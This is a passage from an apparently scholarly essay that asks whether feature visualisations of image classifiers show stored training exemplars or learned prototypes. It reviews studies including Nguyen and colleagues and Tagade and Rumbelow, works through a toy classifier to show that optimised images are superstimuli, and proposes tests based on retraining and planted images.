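A single template would tend to give similar copies, so the differences between the animals need another explanation. One is the diversity term, which rewards differences between images. Olah and colleagues admit that this can produce unnatural differences and add unrelated features such as eyes. Random starting points are another. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, visualised a model that predicts brain activity from video. For a brain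 area that responds to faces, runs from different random starts gave different arrangements of eyes, noses and jaws. The runs differed only in their starting noise, though an observer might take the results for different remembered people.

A recognisable detail is better evidence of stored exemplars than variety is, but only if it comes from one training image. A leash is not such a detail, because many photographs of dogs include one, and a prototype that summarised common combinations would include one too. The same applies to a fish in an image for the class "fishing reel". When Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph of a fish in that class, the program added more fish rather than reels.

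Other runs by Nguyen and colleagues come closer to testing whether the images recover particular photographs. They started from a training photograph instead of noise, either a close-up of ostrich heads against blue sky or a distant view of ostriches on a plain. The program produced the same type of scene each time, but the details changed, including the number of birds. When they started from blends of the two photographs, the results usually resembled one type of scene or the other, not a mixture.

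A system that retrieves exemplars might also settle on one of two blended memories. It should then restore that memory's details, but these runs restored only colours, layout and theme. This result fits a network with several general types of ostrich picture better than one with copies of particular pictures, but it doesn't rule out copies, because the constraints redraw the main subject and may erase details that the network has preserved.

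### The strongest input is not the centre of the class

The third premise requires that an image with the highest possible class score show the prototype, if there is one. This is false even for a classifier that stores only prototypes.

Suppose two classes have the averages (2,1) and (1,2) in a space of two features. The classifier chooses the nearer average, so it can score an input by how much closer it is to the first than to the second. With squared distances, and after dividing by 2, the score for the first class is

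$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert x-\mu_2\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_1\rVert^2\big) = x_1 - x_2$$

The score is 1 at the first class's average, (2, 1), and 3.16 at (1.58, −1.58), which is the same distance from the origin. This higher-scoring point is 2.61 away from the first class's average, nearly twice the distance between the two class averages. It exaggerates the difference between the classes and makes the second feature negative, although that feature is positive in the first class's average. If features cannot fall below zero, as in many networks, the highest-scoring point at that distance from the origin is (2.24, 0), which still scores more than twice as high as the first class's average.

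Gradient ascent on this score never stops by itself, because each step adds the same amount to $x_1$ and subtracts it from $x_2$. A penalty of $\lambda(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ makes it stop at $(1/(2\lambda), -1/(2\lambda))$. With $\lambda = 0.25$ this is (2,−2), and with $\lambda = 1$ it is (0.5,−0.5). Neither is the prototype, and the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ determines which one appears.

A deep classifier's class scores are linear in its last-layer features, so they have the same property. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) accordingly describes feature visualisations as superstimuli, artificial stimuli that provoke a stronger response than any natural one. In Bladon and Bent's model, the predicted activity of the face area was 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.343 for an optimised image, about four times as much. They conclude that the method produces "super-stimuli rather than canonical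 exemplars".

The result of the ascent depends on both what a model stores and how it turns distance into a score. The table gives the result for some simple models when the ascent takes place in the psychological space.

| Model of the class | Where the ascent ends |
|---|---|
| One prototype, with similarity that falls off with distance | At the prototype |
| One prototype per class, with a linear score | Beyond the class average, on the side away from the other classes |
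| Several well-separated prototypes | At one of them, depending on the starting point |
| Exemplars, with similarity that falls off steeply | At one remembered member, depending on the starting point |
| Exemplars, with similarity that falls off slowly | Near the average of the members |

The last two rows follow from adding up similarities, as in Knapp and Anderson's example of four dots around a prototype. The sum is highest at the remembered members if they are far apart, and near their average if they are close together.

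None of these models predicts an image with several members of a category side by side. A standard exemplar model compares the *whole* input with each stored example, and a picture of four dogs may not resemble any stored picture of one dog. A model that compared each patch of the image with stored patches could produce crowded images, but so could a model that compared each patch with one template.

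If the network compared inputs with many exemplars, and similarity fell steeply with distance, different starting points should lead to different images. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues found in 2009 that many random starts usually led to the same final image. In Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments on hidden units, starts as different as a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. This is some evidence against separate exemplars in those units. But Bladon and Bent's runs produced different images, and the constraints vary between studies, so the pattern is not general.

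### One class, several prototypes

Even clearly different images for one class would be consistent with either stored exemplars or several prototypes, as in the cluster models that lie between the two theories. Nguyen and colleagues' main method shows how several prototypes could produce such images. For each ImageNet class, they recorded the network's features for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs. They compressed the features to two dimensions, divided the photographs into ten clusters, and averaged the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre. They then started the ascent from each of these ten averages.

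The images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on a white background, green peppers on the plant and peppers on a cutting board. Those for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a cashier and the front of a shop seen from the car park. For two of the produce images, the network's top classes were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second.

Nguyen and colleagues call these types facets and argue that units at every level have them, with more variety in later layers. One late unit seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so it may respond to anything underwater.

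These facets come only partly from the network. The researchers set their number at ten, and the starting images already contained each cluster's colours and rough layout. But the ascent sometimes departed from its starting image, turning a stuffed or cut-open pepper into a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers are so common that the ascent tends to produce them. Either explanation would be surprising if the network stored each training photograph faithfully and the ascent retrieved it.

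They also tried starting from a single photograph and from averages of 50, 100 and 200, but averages of 15 gave the best images. This is weak evidence about what the network stores, because they judged the images by eye. Still, averages of small groups worked better than single photographs, which fits a model with several prototypes better than an exemplar model.

### When researchers call the same images prototypes

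Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, interpret feature visualisations the opposite way. They call an image the network's "learned prototype" for a class if it gets a high class score and produces activity close to the average for real images of that class. Their method changes the pixels directly, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and applies random transformations tuned to keep the network's internal activity natural. They intended this as an answer to Geirhos and colleagues. They also point out that the limitation in Geirhos and colleagues' proof applies to any finite test, since two networks can agree on every test image and differ elsewhere.

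Tagade and Rumbelow tested their generated images for 11 ImageNet classes. For each class, they averaged the activity that 100 photographs produced in every layer, then checked whether the generated image was closer to this average than individual photographs typically were. It was closer in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers (82.1%) and in 150 of the 223 layers they measured in InceptionV1 (67.2%). The mean rank correlation with the class average was 0.54 for generated images and 0.50 for photographs.

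This is good evidence that visualisations need not take an unnatural route through the network, but it does not establish that the network stores a prototype. The average comes from photographs that the researchers fed in, and they had tuned the method towards natural activity. A blend of several stored exemplars would also pass the test. If photographs of a class vary independently around their average, a blend of four has a quarter of the variance of a single photograph, so it will usually lie closer to the average.

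Görgün and colleagues likewise describe the images from *VITAL* as "prototypical". Their method averages the features of reference images and makes a new image to match that average, so it would give prototype-like images whether the network relied on prototypes or exemplars. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the word for real photographs. It compares "prototypical examples" of concepts such as cars and boats with synthetic images for the same concepts and finds that the two sets show consistent patterns.

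Researchers use "exemplar" and "prototype" for what may be the same strongly activating photograph. In this literature, using either word does not mean that researchers have found out what the network has stored.

### Tests that would bear on the claim

The most direct test is to check whether visualisations resemble the training images more closely than other images of the same class. Researchers could train a network on half the photographs of each class, make 100 visualisations, and search both halves for the closest match to each one. If the visualisations do not depend on particular training images, about 50 of the matches should come from the training half. If 90 did, that would be evidence of stored examples, especially if the visualisations and their matches shared oddities such as a watermark or an unusual object.

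Such a test would need a visualisation method that does not use training photographs as starting points or references, which rules out the methods of Nguyen and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues. The search should also measure similarity with a different network's features. In the visualised network's own features, training photographs gather more tightly around the class average than new ones, so they could be closer to a visualisation even if it copies none of them.

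A match would not show that the image caused the detail, but retraining could settle the question. As in Feldman and Zhang's experiments on memorisation, researchers could train many networks on random subsets of the images, then compare the visualisations from networks trained with a particular image and networks trained without it. They would need several networks of each kind, because networks that differ only in their random starting weights may also give different visualisations. If a detail appeared only when the image was in the training set, the visualisation would depend on that exemplar.

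Researchers could also plant an exemplar by adding a dog photograph with an artificial pattern to the training set, then check whether the pattern appears in the visualisation for "dog". They could add the photograph once, ten times or a hundred times to find out how many copies it takes for the pattern to appear.

These tests would be easier to interpret if researchers first tried the method on networks whose contents they know. They could usefully compare Singh and colleagues' networks that have one centre per class with those that have thousands of centres, provided the centres in the latter stayed fixed at training images. If both kinds gave similar visualisations, researchers could not use the method to tell prototypes from exemplars in ordinary networks.

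One result suggests that feature visualisation can miss stored exemplars. The small classifiers that Haim and colleagues studied had stored individual photographs, but searching for images that produce an extreme output, as feature visualisation does, did not reveal them.
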